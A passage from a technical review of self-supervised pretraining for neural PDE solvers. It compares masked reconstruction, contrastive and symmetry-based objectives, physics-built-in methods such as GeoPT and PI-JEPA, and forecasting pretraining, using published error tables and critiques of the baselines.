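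| Extra input to the solver | Heat | Advection | Burgers | Navier-Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 2.301 | 0.417 | 0.466 |
| Random encoder, trained with the solver | 0.152 | 1.909 | 0.241 | 0.514 |
| Masked encoder, frozen | 0.233 | 1.179 | 0.252 | 0.590 |
| Masked encoder, fine-tuned | 0.128 | 1.135 | 0.198 | 0.477 |
| True coefficients | 0.118 | 2.531 | 0.149 | 0.445 |

Adding the frozen encoder cut the solver's error by 40 to 49 per cent on the three familiar equations. But a randomly initialized encoder trained with the solver did better than the frozen one on the heat equation and slightly better on Burgers' equation. Much of the improvement evidently comes from giving the solver a second network, regardless of what that network learned beforehand. The same was true in most of the study's forecasting tests.

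The fairest test of pretraining compares the two encoders that were trained with the solver. In this comparison, masked pretraining reduced the error by 16 per cent on the heat equation, 41 per cent on advection and 18 per cent on Burgers' equation. These gains were for new coefficients and a new task. On Navier-Stokes, the only new equation in the table, neither masked encoder improved on the solver alone, though results varied by about 0.1 between runs.

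The gains were smaller in one dimension. On KdV-Burgers itself, the solver's error was 1.060 with the fine-tuned masked encoder and 1.041 with the random encoder, a difference within the noise. Supplying the true coefficients gave an error of 0.936, so for a simple system with known coefficients, it is probably better to supply them than to use an encoder.

The results were similar for sharpening coarse fields. On two-dimensional advection, the frozen encoder lowered the error from 2.014 to 0.659, while a randomly initialized encoder trained on the task lowered it to 0.804. On Navier-Stokes, every encoder made the result slightly worse.

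Zhou and Barati Farimani say the practical value of a more versatile encoder is unclear, because forecasting is so important and they expect models pretrained directly on forecasting to do better. Fine-tuning is also slow because the encoder has to process every patch, without the speedup from masking in pretraining.

### The physics added through the training data

The researchers enlarged their data using symmetries, which are changes that turn one valid solution into another. In one dimension, these were shifts in time, shifts in space and a boost, which raises the whole wave by a constant and makes it drift sideways. Augmenting half of the samples lowered the reconstruction error from 0.00248 to 0.00117, while augmenting all of them lowered it to 0.00137.

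Knowledge of the equations therefore halved the error on the masked task. The study doesn't report whether it also improved coefficient estimates, and low reconstruction error is weak evidence that it did.

The boost also makes one-dimensional advection less of a new equation than it appears. In KdV-Burgers, a small ripple on a flat background of height U travels at speed αU, just as an advected wave travels at speed c. The boost adds such backgrounds, so although KdV-Burgers has no advection term, the augmented data contains more solutions that look advected.

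### Pretraining on fields without solutions

Chen, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Operator Learning via Unsupervised Pretraining and In-Context Learning*, aimed to reduce the number of simulations needed. They pretrained a network only on the inputs to an equation, such as a heat source or a single snapshot of a flow, and used solved examples only for fine-tuning. In pretraining, the network received a field with some values hidden and the rest blurred, and learned to restore the original.

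Their explanation of why this should work is nearly the opposite of the low-bias argument. They describe masking and blurring as ways to introduce invariances into the network, whose output should not depend on where the sensors are or how sharp the recording is. On this view, masking is useful because it adds an assumption that suits scientific data.

The group tested the method on Poisson's equation and the Helmholtz equation, which describe steady fields and steady waves, and on two systems that change in time, a pair of reacting chemicals and a Navier-Stokes flow. On every system, pretrained networks needed fewer solved examples to match the best result of networks trained from scratch. Pretraining saved between about 500 and 6,000 examples in four of the five experiments, and more in the fifth. It also improved forecasts of real smoke plumes and air temperature, where the data are measurements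 rather than simulations with known coefficients.

Hiding values often contributed nothing to these gains. Wuyang Chen and colleagues searched for the best masking ratio at 38 combinations of equation and number of solved examples, and in 21 of them the best ratio was zero. With no masking, the network only had to reconstruct a field that was either blurred or unchanged. For Poisson's equation, zero was best at every dataset size. For Navier-Stokes, 70 per cent was best with 8 to 32 examples, but 5 per cent was best with 256 or more. This fits the idea that masking works as regularisation when data are scarce. The results for reacting chemicals don't fit it, since zero was best for the smallest datasets and 90 per cent for a medium-sized one.

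The saving in computation is also less certain than the saving in solved examples. For the reacting chemicals, generating 1,000 initial conditions took 30 seconds, compared with 6,657 seconds for the full solutions. But the pretraining data for this system were 76,760 shuffled snapshots from a forecasting dataset. That number matches 760 solved trajectories of 101 snapshots each, so the "unlabelled" data apparently also had to be generated with the solver.

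These experiments mainly test whether pretraining transfers to a new task, from restoring an input to solving the same equation. The group also tested transfer to a new equation, and a network pretrained on Poisson's equation and fine-tuned on Helmholtz did worse than one pretrained on Helmholtz. Pretraining on both equations together worked better than pretraining on either alone, so adding a second equation helped when the target equation was also included. For coefficients outside the training range, the group improved predictions by averaging the solutions of similar solved examples at test time, but this is a separate technique and isn't evidence about masking.

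Another experiment kept the pretraining objective roughly the same but changed the data. The researchers started with a masked autoencoder pretrained on videos of human actions and fine-tuned it on Navier-Stokes flow. With few simulations to train on, it did worse than a network that started from random weights. If masking most of the input were enough to produce a general representation, the pretrained encoder should have had at least a small advantage.

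### Coupled fields and chaotic systems

Many physical systems have several interacting fields, such as the velocity and pressure of a fluid, and the set of fields varies between systems. *Pretraining Codomain Attention Neural Operators for Solving Multiphysics PDEs* (Rahman, George and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoDA-NO, a network that treats each field, instead of each patch of space, as a unit and combines information across fields. One model can therefore accept systems with different numbers of fields. Zhou and Barati Farimani place CoDA-NO among the methods that use masking or added noise.

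Rahman and colleagues pretrain the network without labels on several systems of equations and evaluate it with only a few examples of each target system. This tests whether the network generalizes across equations when some further training is allowed. But the network can accept a new set of variables because its architecture assumes that a system consists of separate, interacting fields. Success in such a test would therefore be due to both the architecture and the pretraining.

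*Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2026) has the widest test on new equations. It uses ordinary differential equations, which describe a few quantities changing in time, with no spatial dimension. Lai, Bao and Gilpin randomly altered and combined 129 known chaotic systems and kept about 20,000 new ones that were still chaotic. For testing, they held out 20 of the original systems and all their descendants, about 9,300 systems in total. Without further training, a transformer with 21 million parameters forecast the held-out systems with smaller errors than several general-purpose forecasting models, some of them much larger.

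Lai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and found that masking had a mixed effect. Pretraining the network to fill in hidden stretches before training it to forecast clearly reduced its forecasting error, but made it less accurate when it had to continue from its own predictions. One possible reason is that a hidden stretch has correct values on both sides, whereas a network continuing from its own predictions has only those to build on, but the experiment doesn't test this. They list the loss of accuracy as a limitation and call the choice of a natural pretraining task for dynamics a basic open question.

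Masked pretraining also interfered with the physics built into Panda. The model expands each stretch of data into products and sine waves of its values, an idea from Koopman operator theory. These features improved forecasts without masked pretraining but made them worse with it. For long forecasts, the researchers recommend the built-in features.

Panda even forecast two PDEs absent from its training data, the flame equation and the swirling wake behind a cylinder, more accurately than the models it was compared with. Lai and colleagues attribute this to training on many variables at once and letting them exchange information, not to masking. They also found that, with the total amount of data fixed, errors on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of different training systems rose from about 156 to 20,000.

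### Shapes, snapshots and the choice of target

Engineers often need to know the flow around a complicated object, with data at scattered points instead of on a grid. *Geometry Meets Physics* describes two kinds of pretraining for this, both using data generated during training and never stored.

For flows that change in time, the network is pretrained on single snapshots of solutions to seven simple equations. It receives the field at one set of points and reconstructs it at another. It is then fine-tuned on the full training sets. Compared with the same network without pretraining, its errors ten steps ahead were 22 per cent lower for the flame equation, 23 per cent lower for flow past an ellipse and 15 per cent lower for the deformation of a crashing car. The flame equation was one of the seven used in pretraining, so only the ellipse and the car test a new equation. Both also test a new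 task, since pretraining used only single snapshots. The car is the most striking case because none of the seven equations describes bending metal.

For steady flows, the network learns geometry and no physics. The program assembles random cubes, spheres and tetrahedra and gives the network points on and around them. The network then predicts properties of the shape, usually at other points. The researchers varied which properties it had to predict and measured the error after fine-tuning on the airflow around cars:

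| Predicted in pretraining | 16 cars | 32 cars | 64 cars | 128 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.412 | 0.348 | 0.187 | 0.099 |
| Whether a point is inside the shape | 0.424 | 0.379 | 0.243 | 0.138 |
| Distance and direction to the surface | 0.402 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.103 |
| Orientation and curvature of the surface | 0.387 | 0.311 | 0.182 | 0.101 |
| Distance, orientation and curvature | 0.346 | 0.299 | 0.178 | 0.097 |

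Pretraining the network only to predict whether a point is inside the shape made it worse than no pretraining at every dataset size. The most helpful targets describe which way a surface faces and how it bends, which strongly affects the thin layer of air next to it. Someone who knows aerodynamics would choose these targets, and *Geometry Meets Physics* presents the method as a way to instil geometric and physical biases. Masking is a small part of the method. Some network designs can only give outputs at the points they receive, and for those the researchers drop the separate target points. They don't test how much hiding points contributes in the other designs.

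For this network, the benefit also shrinks as data become plentiful. Pretraining reduced its error by 16 per cent with 16 cars, but by only 1 per cent with the entire dataset. For another network design, pretraining gave no benefit with 16 or 32 cars but reduced error by 16 per cent with 128. These results concern a new task as well as new shapes, which are a kind of new boundary condition.

### What "better than no pretraining" leaves open

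A network without pretraining is a weak baseline for judging a pretraining objective, because pretraining also adds data. In the one-dimensional tests by Zhou and Barati Farimani, the masked encoder learned from 10,000 simulations before it received the 2,000 labelled ones, while the network trained from random weights had only the 2,000. A next-step model pretrained on the same 10,000 simulations would have had the same advantage, as would a network trained to estimate the known coefficients of all 12,000. Masking could therefore show a large gain over no pretraining even if it were the worst way to use the extra data.

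To test whether rival objectives lose useful information, an experiment must change only the objective and keep the data, network and computation the same. Wuyang Chen and colleagues partly do this with a comparison on air temperature. Their method clearly beat MoCo v2, but MoCo v2 is a contrastive method whose assumptions were made for photographs.

One of Zhou and Barati Farimani's two comparisons, the basis for their remark about "minimal inductive bias", measures distances between representations, where smaller is better. The masked encoder had the lowest average distance, 0.80, against 1.01 and 1.02 for two next-step networks and 1.22 for a contrastive encoder. It had the smallest distance between successive moments of one film, and between the summed representations of a heat film and a Burgers film and the representation of a film obeying both equations. But it had the largest distance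 of the four between films with the same coefficients and different starting conditions. The measure also doesn't include whether films of different systems are far apart, so an encoder can score well by ignoring differences that matter.

In another, more useful comparison, they pretrained a masked and a contrastive encoder on the same KdV-Burgers data and used each to help a solver forecast. On KdV-Burgers, the errors were similar, at 1.183 with the masked encoder and 1.171 with the contrastive one. On advection, which was not in the pretraining data, the error was 0.299 with the masked encoder and 0.555 with the contrastive one, hardly better than the solver's 0.567 without either encoder.

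This result is the study's best support for the idea that similarity-based training discards information that other tasks need, but it may depend on how the contrastive method forms its pairs. The method uses symmetries of the equation, and for KdV-Burgers these include the boost, which is like filming from a moving cart. An encoder that learns to treat a film and its boosted copy alike learns to ignore the speed c of an advected wave. If the pairs included boosts, leaving them out might have closed much of the gap.

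## Objectives with more physics built in

If an encoder fails because its training taught it to ignore the speed of a wave, it may need better training pairs rather than less built-in physics. Training an encoder to treat a photograph and a recoloured copy alike relies on a guess that colour is unimportant, which is wrong if the task is to sort ripe tomatoes from green ones. For an equation, the transformations that turn one solution into another can be derived mathematically. In *Lie Point Symmetry Data Augmentation for Neural PDE Solvers*, Brandstetter, Welling and Worrall (2022) derived exhaustive lists of these transformations, which they say is impossible in other fields. Forecasting networks trained with the transformed solutions needed roughly a tenth as many simulations.

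Transforming an existing solution takes almost no computation compared with running a new simulation. Without the transformed solutions, a network has to use scarce data to learn that heat spreads by the same rule at both ends of a copper rod, which physicists already know.

### The symmetries of Burgers' equation

Mathematicians call these transformations Lie point symmetries. Each turns one solution into another and has an adjustable strength ε, with ε = 0 changing nothing. Burgers' equation with viscosity ν is

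∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

and Mialon, Garrido and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Symmetries for Partial Differential Equations*, list five symmetries for it:

| Symmetry | Position becomes | Time becomes | Velocity becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shift | x + ε | t | u |
| Time shift | x | t + ε | u |
| Moving frame (boost) | x + εt | t | u + ε |
| Scaling | e^ε x | e^(2ε) t | e^(−ε) u |
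| Projective | x/(1 − εt) | t/(1 − εt) | u + ε(x − tu) |

Shifting a solution in space or time gives another solution because the equation is the same at every place and time. Changing to a moving frame gives the new film v(x, t) = u(x − εt, t) + ε. Its drift adds −ε ∂u/∂x to the first term of the equation, its extra velocity adds +ε ∂u/∂x to the second, and the two cancel. The new film therefore satisfies the same equation with the same viscosity ν, so an encoder can ignore the change of frame and still record ν.

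The list of symmetries has to match the exact form of the equation. Mialon and colleagues point out that a table by Brandstetter and colleagues lists the symmetries of a different form of Burgers' equation under the standard form. The error did not affect Brandstetter and colleagues' experiments, because they applied symmetries to the heat equation and then converted the solutions.

### Training an encoder to ignore them

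Mialon and colleagues took two crops from each simulation, applied random symmetry transformations to them and trained an encoder with the VICReg loss to give both crops similar representations. They trained a separate encoder for each equation, froze it and fitted a small head to estimate an unknown quantity. The comparison network had the same design and used the same kinds of symmetry augmentation, but learned only from the labels. They also gave the frozen representation to a forecasting network as extra input.

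| Equation | Quantity estimated | Error, labels only | Error, frozen encoder | Forecast error without and with the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KdV (shallow-water waves) | Initial condition | 0.102 | 0.033 | 0.508, 0.330 |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | Initial condition | 0.117 | 0.042 | 0.549, 0.381 |
| Burgers | Viscosity | 1.18% | 0.97% | 0.110, 0.108 |
| Navier-Stokes, 2D | Buoyancy force | 0.0078 | 0.0038 | 0.00237, 0.00235 |

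The estimates are good evidence that this kind of pretraining works. On Burgers' equation, the frozen encoder still performed better when its unlabelled dataset was half the size of the labelled one, so extra data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Forecasts improved by about a third on two equations and hardly at all on the others. For Navier-Stokes, supplying the true buoyancy lowered the forecast error to 0.00201, and the representation achieved only about 6 per cent of that reduction.

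Much of the benefit does not depend on knowing the equation. Crops alone gave about two thirds of the total improvement over training on labels, reducing the error in estimating buoyancy to 0.0051. Adding sideways shifts reduced it to 0.0041, and the best combination of symmetries to 0.0038. Time shifts and scaling made almost no difference. Cropping also assumes that the quantity being estimated is the same throughout the film, but this is true of the coefficients of many equations.

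Choosing the symmetries also requires knowing the task, and an encoder tailored to a task is less general by design. Mialon and colleagues used all the symmetries for forecasting, but dropped time shifts and scaling when recovering the initial condition of a KdV wave, because both change the answer.

### Grouping films by their coefficients

Lorsung and Barati Farimani (2024), in *PICL*, use the coefficients themselves to decide which films are alike. They write the strengths of nonlinear advection, diffusion and linear advection as a list θ, and define the similarity of two films as

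ψ = √|θᵢ · θⱼ| / max(‖θᵢ‖, ‖θⱼ‖)

A heat film with a diffusion coefficient of 5 has a similarity of 0.995 to a Burgers film with the same diffusion and an advection coefficient of 0.5, because diffusion dominates both. If the diffusion coefficient is 0.2 and the advection coefficient 5, the similarity drops to 0.04. The loss is

L = ψ d²/2 + (1 − ψ) max(τ − d, 0)²/2

which pulls similar films together and pushes dissimilar ones apart until their distance d reaches a margin τ. To calculate d, the researchers take the change between frames of the input and compare it with the change that one step of a simple solver makes to the network's output. The solver step uses the true coefficients.

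In one dimension, pretraining cut the total error of long forecasts of single equations about a hundredfold. The pretrained and baseline networks were similarly accurate over one step, so most of the reduction came from the baseline becoming unstable over many steps. In two dimensions, the errors fell by 1 to 4 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

When Lorsung and Barati Farimani removed the solver step, the representation neatly separated every combination of coefficients, but the network failed to learn during fine-tuning. Separating the coefficients is evidently not enough for forecasting. They acknowledge that the method requires exact knowledge of the governing equations. It therefore can't use recordings with unknown coefficients, where pretraining without labels would be most valuable.

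### Particles that stick to shapes

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoPT*, build in much less physics and apply it more widely. The team, from MIT and Tsinghua University, includes Kaiming He, who led the original work on masked autoencoders for images. They argue that masking and similarity-based training can teach a network only about what its pretraining data contain. Three-dimensional shapes are plentiful, but a car's shape alone contains no information about the wind.

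Their solution is to add made-up motion. A program places particles on and around a shape and gives each a random velocity v:

dx/dt = v until the particle touches the shape, and 0 afterwards

The network receives the shape, the starting points and the velocities, and predicts each particle's distance and direction from the surface at several moments along its path. Generating 1.35 million training samples, using 100 sets of velocities for each of more than 10,000 cars, aircraft and boats, took about three days on 80 processor cores. By comparison, a single sample in DrivAerML, a collection of detailed airflow simulations, can take 61,000 processor-hours.

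For fine-tuning, researchers replace the random velocities with velocities that describe the task, such as the wind's speed and direction. In a crash, the velocities point in the direction of the impact and decrease with distance from it. On five benchmarks covering cars, aircraft, ships and crashes, the pretrained network needed 20 to 60 per cent fewer simulations to match a network trained from scratch on the full set of about 100, and it learned up to twice as fast. The reduction was largest for ship hulls, whose shapes varied most. The network also transferred to light bouncing around a box, where its error was 0.090, compared with 0.097 from scratch.

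The built-in motion does not describe air correctly. Shipps (2026), in *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range*, describes particles that stick to an object on contact, whereas air flows around it. The assumption that something travels in a direction until a surface gets in the way seems to help because it is crude enough to fit many systems. This is the best evidence for built-in physics, since it suggests that a well-chosen assumption can make a representation *more* widely useful.

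It is less clear that motion is essential. *Geometry Meets Physics* reports lower errors and faster learning on DrivAerML for its pretrained networks. Wu and colleagues found that pretraining on static shapes made forecasts worse than no pretraining, which they attribute to the absence of dynamics. But their static targets were distances to the surface. In the comparison of targets for car airflow described earlier, distances alone hardly helped, but adding orientation and curvature did, so poor targets may explain part of the failure.

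### One predictor for each physical process

Programs that simulate underground flow often split each time step into parts, first solving for pressure, then moving the fluids and then letting chemicals react. *PI-JEPA* splits latent prediction in the same way, with a separate predictor for each process that passes its result to the next. The loss also penalises violations of the governing equations. Pretraining uses maps of how easily fluid passes through rock, which a computer can generate in milliseconds without solving any equation.

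The table compares the fine-tuned network with the same design trained from scratch and with a Fourier neural operator. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

| System | Solved examples | Pretrained | From scratch | Fourier operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fluid in rock | 10 | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.852 |
| One fluid in rock | 100 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.392 |
| One fluid in rock | 500 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
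| CO₂ and water | 100 | 0.425 | 0.437 | 1.162 |
| CO₂ and water | 500 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 1.185 |
| Flow with reactions | 100 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.146 |
| Flow with reactions | 500 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.122 |

The large differences in this table are between network designs, and the Fourier operator's errors above 1 suggest that this baseline was working poorly. Pretraining had a much smaller effect in most rows, reducing errors by 3 to 14 per cent, but it nearly tripled them with 500 examples of reacting flow.

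The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using 100 examples of the single-fluid system. Removing the separate predictors raised the error from 0.188 to 0.218, while removing the penalty for violating the equations lowered it to 0.173. They conclude that the split by process is essential and that the equation penalty does not help, possibly because a coarse grid makes it inaccurate.

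The evidence for the split is weaker than it looks. The split improves results for flow of a single fluid, but the researchers say this system has no separate processes to split, so the gain can't come from matching the physics. It might come from the extra predictor layers. Also, the full model's error is 0.188 in this test but 0.220 in the main results, for the same system and number of examples. That difference is as large as the effect of the split.

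### Where a symmetry stops holding

A symmetry carries over to another equation only if that equation has it too. Space shifts hold for any equation whose coefficients are the same everywhere, and *Strategies for Pretraining Neural Operators* (2024) uses no other symmetry because the rest did not apply to all its equations. Boosts hold for Burgers' equation, KdV, Kuramoto-Sivashinsky and Navier-Stokes. Applied to a film of the heat equation, the same boost gives

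∂v/∂t + ε ∂v/∂x = ν ∂²v/∂x²

which describes heat carried by a wind of speed ε. An encoder trained on such pairs would learn to ignore wind. Even among Burgers-type equations, the boost depends on the coefficient α in front of the term u ∂u/∂x, because the frame has to move at speed αε. If α varies between films and nobody knows it, nobody can apply the boost correctly.

Walls also break symmetries. In the Navier-Stokes films, the fluid is at rest at the walls, and a boost would set it moving there, so Mialon and colleagues could use only weak transformations. They add that cropping helps because it trains the encoder to ignore whether a crop came from near a wall. Similarly, a heater fixed at one point on a rod breaks the symmetry under shifts in space, unless the shift moves the heater too.

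A symmetry transformation can also mimic a force. Filming from an accelerating cart makes everything appear to feel an extra uniform force, much like the buoyancy that the Navier-Stokes encoder was supposed to measure. Mialon and colleagues included this transformation, but only at strengths that changed the force by at most 0.02, while its true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. At full strength, the transformation could have removed the information needed to measure buoyancy.

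A dataset may also lack a symmetry that its equation has, for example if every rod starts out hot on the left. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) analyses this for linear regression. If the target has the symmetry and there are enough examples, augmentation always helps. With 100 examples and 50 parameters, of which the symmetry leaves 10 free, augmentation cuts the expected error from 1.02 to 0.11 times the noise variance. Averaging a trained model's predictions over the symmetry instead can make them much worse if the data lack it.

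### The reply from weak bias

Zhou and Barati Farimani prefer masking partly because the same procedure applies to any equation, with no symmetries to derive and no solver to write. Supporters can also argue that networks learn simple symmetries without having them built in. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) found that two network designs respected spatial shift symmetry to within about one per cent, without training on shifted copies of the data.

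More data also reduces the advantage of built-in symmetry, though perhaps not to zero. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) studied networks that estimate the effect of turbulence too fine for a simulation's grid. With the full dataset, a convolutional network trained without rotated copies nearly caught up with one trained on them. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) found that, with enough training, data augmentation could make up for the lack of built-in symmetry when modelling colliding rigid bodies. But networks with built-in symmetry performed better at every compute budget they tested. Physics has small datasets and limited computation, so both results favour building in symmetries that are known to hold.

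Researchers can also add physics after pretraining, which would leave the encoder general. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* describes training on the equation's residual, the amount by which a prediction violates the equation. This method needs no solved examples and extrapolates in a physically consistent way, but training is often unstable unless researchers combine it with data. Researchers don't always need to know the equation. In *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), a program found symmetries from the data alone, and using them to augment the data improved long forecasts by over 20 per cent, about as much as using the true symmetries did.

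Training on several equations is another way to seek generality, but the results are mixed. *RD-JEPA* (2026) pretrained a latent-prediction model on five reaction-diffusion equations. With one, five or ten films of each of three new equations, the model had lower average errors than all five competing designs, though none of those had been trained on the first five equations. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026), by contrast, pretraining on related equations roughly doubled the error on a new one, from 0.094 to 0.186, and three times as much fine-tuning did not help.

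None of these studies measures the loss of generality expected under the argument for weak bias. Mialon and colleagues trained one encoder per equation and left mixtures for later because differences in time and length scales caused problems in preliminary trials. Lorsung and Barati Farimani tested on the three equations they had pretrained on. *PI-JEPA* moved an encoder from single-fluid flow to reacting flow. Its error with 100 examples was 0.092, compared with 0.082 from scratch, but the ranges overlap and there was no encoder with less physics to compare. Zhou and Barati Farimani's comparison of masked and contrastive encoders on advection still comes closest to a measurement, but it changed the whole objective, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the symmetries.

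## Direct comparisons of objectives on simulated physics

Zhou and Barati Farimani later compared masking with seven other objectives in *Strategies for Pretraining Neural Operators*, written with two colleagues. They pretrained four small network designs on the same 9,216 two-dimensional simulations, divided equally between the heat, advection and Burgers' equations. They then fine-tuned each network on 500 simulations of a single equation and measured the accuracy of its forecasts, averaging over five runs. Only the objective changed within each design, so this is a much fairer test of masking than a comparison with no pretraining.

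One objective was forecasting itself, which the group calls transfer learning. The network received eight snapshots and predicted the next eight, as it would in the test. Other objectives were to restore the 75 per cent of patches hidden by a mask, to calculate the field's derivatives, and to estimate the equation's coefficients. A contrastive objective grouped sequences of snapshots by their coefficients, using the PICL loss of Lorsung and Barati Farimani. The last three objectives came from computer vision: detecting whether snapshots were out of order, sorting them, and solving a jigsaw of shuffled blocks.

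Besides the Fourier neural operator, the designs were DeepONet, U-Net and a transformer called OFormer. DeepONet combines one network for the input field with another for the position where a prediction is needed. U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the field in stages and then enlarges it again. Each cell below gives the best objective and its effect on forecasting error relative to no pretraining, followed by the effect of masking.

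| Network | Heat | Advection | Burgers | Navier-Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier operator | Derivatives −14%; masking +46% | Forecasting −7%; masking −4% | Contrastive −1%; masking +7% | No pretraining; masking +9% |
| DeepONet | Contrastive −4%; masking −2% | Forecasting −2%; masking +1% | Forecasting −16%; masking +2% | Forecasting −3%; masking +2% |
| OFormer | Forecasting −39%; masking −26% | Contrastive −5%; masking +2% | Forecasting −17%; masking −8% | No pretraining; masking +14% |
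| U-Net | Forecasting −29%; masking −29% | Sorting −2%; masking −1% | Forecasting −10%; masking −4% | Forecasting −2%; masking −1% |

Forecasting was the best pretraining objective in 9 of the 16 combinations of network and equation. Masking was never the best, though it came within half a per cent of the best on the heat equation with the U-Net. It gave a lower error than training without pretraining in half of the combinations, including all four with the U-Net. On Navier-Stokes, the only equation absent from pretraining, no objective reduced the error by more than 3 per cent, and two of the four networks did best without pretraining.

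The group concludes that forecasting and physics-based objectives generally work best, and that objectives taken directly from computer vision often make results worse. Pretraining the OFormer to detect shuffled snapshots, for example, raised its error on the heat equation more than fivefold. They argue that forecasting works well because a simulation already provides the next snapshot as a label, so a stand-in task has no obvious advantage.

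### Masking on new coefficients and new equations

In a second kind of test, the networks predicted snapshot 32 directly from the first eight, after pretraining on that same prediction in the case of forecasting. The group also ran both kinds of test with coefficients from outside the pretraining range. Counting across all of them, this is how often each objective beat no pretraining:

| Objective | Familiar coefficients | New coefficients | Navier-Stokes |
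|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 4 of 8 |
| Contrastive | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 3 of 8 |
| Derivatives | 14 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| Masking | 13 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 1 of 8 |
| Coefficients | 7 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 0 of 8 |

These results slightly support the argument about generality, because forecasting loses some of its advantage when the coefficients are new and masking does not. But the counts don't reflect the size of the differences. For the U-Net on heat with new coefficients, masking cut the error of step-by-step forecasts by 46 per cent, while forecasting cut it by 77 per cent. Masking also did badly on the new equation, which is a harder test of generality than new coefficients.

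The forecasting row is also less certain than the others, because the appendix reports the errors of these networks twice, with different values. For example, the U-Net's error in predicting snapshot 32 of Navier-Stokes is 0.140 in one place and 0.268 in the other. The second set of values would change the row to 17, 13 and 3, which would put forecasting slightly behind masking on new coefficients.

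Masking does better against the contrastive objective, at least in some networks. In the step-by-step forecasts, it had the lower error in seven of eight cases with the OFormer and the U-Net, but in only one of eight with the other two designs. The contrastive loss uses the true coefficients and a step of a numerical solver, so where masking won, it beat a method with much more physics built in. The split between architectures also shows that a ranking of objectives found with one may not hold for another.

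The transformer, OFormer, gained most from pretraining. The best objective cut its error on the three familiar equations by an average of 48 per cent with 100 fine-tuning examples and 13 per cent with 1,000. The group suggests that the transformer's weak inductive bias may be the reason, but some of the gain was probably due to its weaker starting point. Even after a 39 per cent improvement on the heat equation, it had a higher error than the DeepONet without pretraining. It was also the smallest network, with 70,000 parameters to the U-Net's million.

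Two features of the study put masking at a disadvantage. First, every test is a forecast, so one objective trains the network on exactly the task it is tested on. Testing only forecasts is a sensible way to choose a pretraining method for forecasting, but it can't show whether a masked encoder would be useful for more tasks.

The other is how the group implemented masking. Unlike the encoder of Kaiming He and colleagues, the networks here needed a complete grid as input, so the researchers filled the hidden patches with a learned placeholder. They therefore pretrained each network on fields that were three-quarters placeholder and gave it complete fields only in fine-tuning. In the earlier study by Zhou and Barati Farimani, the masked encoder was a separate network beside the solver and roughly halved the error on advection. Here, masking changed the error on advection by at most 4 per cent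 in step-by-step forecasts.

Invariance training did even worse, but this rests on one preliminary test, in which pretraining the Fourier operator with the VICReg loss raised its error on the heat equation more than fivefold. Mialon and colleagues had used that loss to train a separate encoder, and it may not suit the forecasting network itself.

### Reading coefficients from three flows

Qu and colleagues tested coefficient estimation, which should suit a general encoder better than forecasting does. They used three systems from *The Well*. Active matter is a fluid full of rod-shaped particles that turn chemical energy into motion. In shear flow, layers of fluid slide past one another, and in Rayleigh-Bénard convection, a fluid layer is heated from below and cooled from above. Each system has two coefficients, and the table gives the mean squared error averaged over both.

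| Model | What it learned to predict | Active matter | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | The next representation | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | Masked raw values | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | The system's evolution, through an inferred rule | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP | The next snapshot | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The masked network's errors were between 1.4 and 2 times those of the JEPA. The difference was just as large when labels were scarce. On shear flow with a tenth of the labels, the JEPA had an error of 0.57 and the masked network 0.98. The JEPA's error with a tenth of the labels was also lower than the masked network's with all of them.

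The JEPA compares representations and predicts forwards in time, both of which should make its representation less general if the argument for masking is right. Yet its representation was the more useful one for a task it had not trained on, which is some evidence against the argument that masking is more general. The result agrees with the theory that latent prediction favours quantities that stay constant during a film.

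It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the objective. The JEPA's encoder was a convolutional network, whose built-in locality helps when data are limited, as they are here, while the masked encoder was a small transformer. Both encoders pretrained for only six passes over the data. If reconstruction is slow to learn features that explain little of the variance, as linear theory predicts, a short training run hurts the masked network more. The group also chose weights for the JEPA's loss that worked well in practice, but they report no similar search over masking ratios or mask shapes, and the masked network always used tube masks.

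One difference favors the masked encoder, which passed 3,072 numbers to the probe for each position in space, while the JEPA passed 128. The masked representation had plenty of room for the coefficients, although the extra numbers could also make a probe overfit when labels are few. The study also did not test an encoder with random weights. An untrained convolutional network might already have outperformed an untrained transformer, in which case pretraining would not explain all of the JEPA's lead.

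### What DISCO and MPP add

DISCO had the lowest error on all three systems. In DISCO, one network infers the parameters of a second, small network from a short run of snapshots. The second network serves as the system's evolution rule, which a numerical integrator applies to move the system forward in time. Qu and colleagues used the first network's output, a list of 384 numbers, as the representation.

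The model's design may explain why those numbers were so informative. The model needs both a starting state and a rule to integrate forward. If the state comes from the snapshots, the 384 numbers need to describe only how the system evolves. For the heated ring, they would have to specify ν but not where the hot spots are. This architecture builds in a strong assumption about physics, and it produced the best representation in the comparison.

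Qu and colleagues class DISCO with the JEPA as a latent-prediction model and contrast both with models that predict raw values. This classification is debatable because DISCO's rule is meant to forecast the system. DISCO's success could equally be evidence that a network can learn the coefficients by forecasting when its architecture separates the rule from the state.

MPP, the next-step model of McCabe and colleagues, is difficult to compare with the other models. The group running the comparison fine-tuned all of MPP but froze the other encoders, which should have helped MPP. However, MPP's pretraining data did not include the three systems, whereas DISCO was pretrained on the collection they come from. Even so, MPP beat the masked network on shear flow and convection, and it also beat the JEPA on convection. The study's conclusion that latent prediction is consistently more informative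 than next-step prediction is therefore stronger than its results support.

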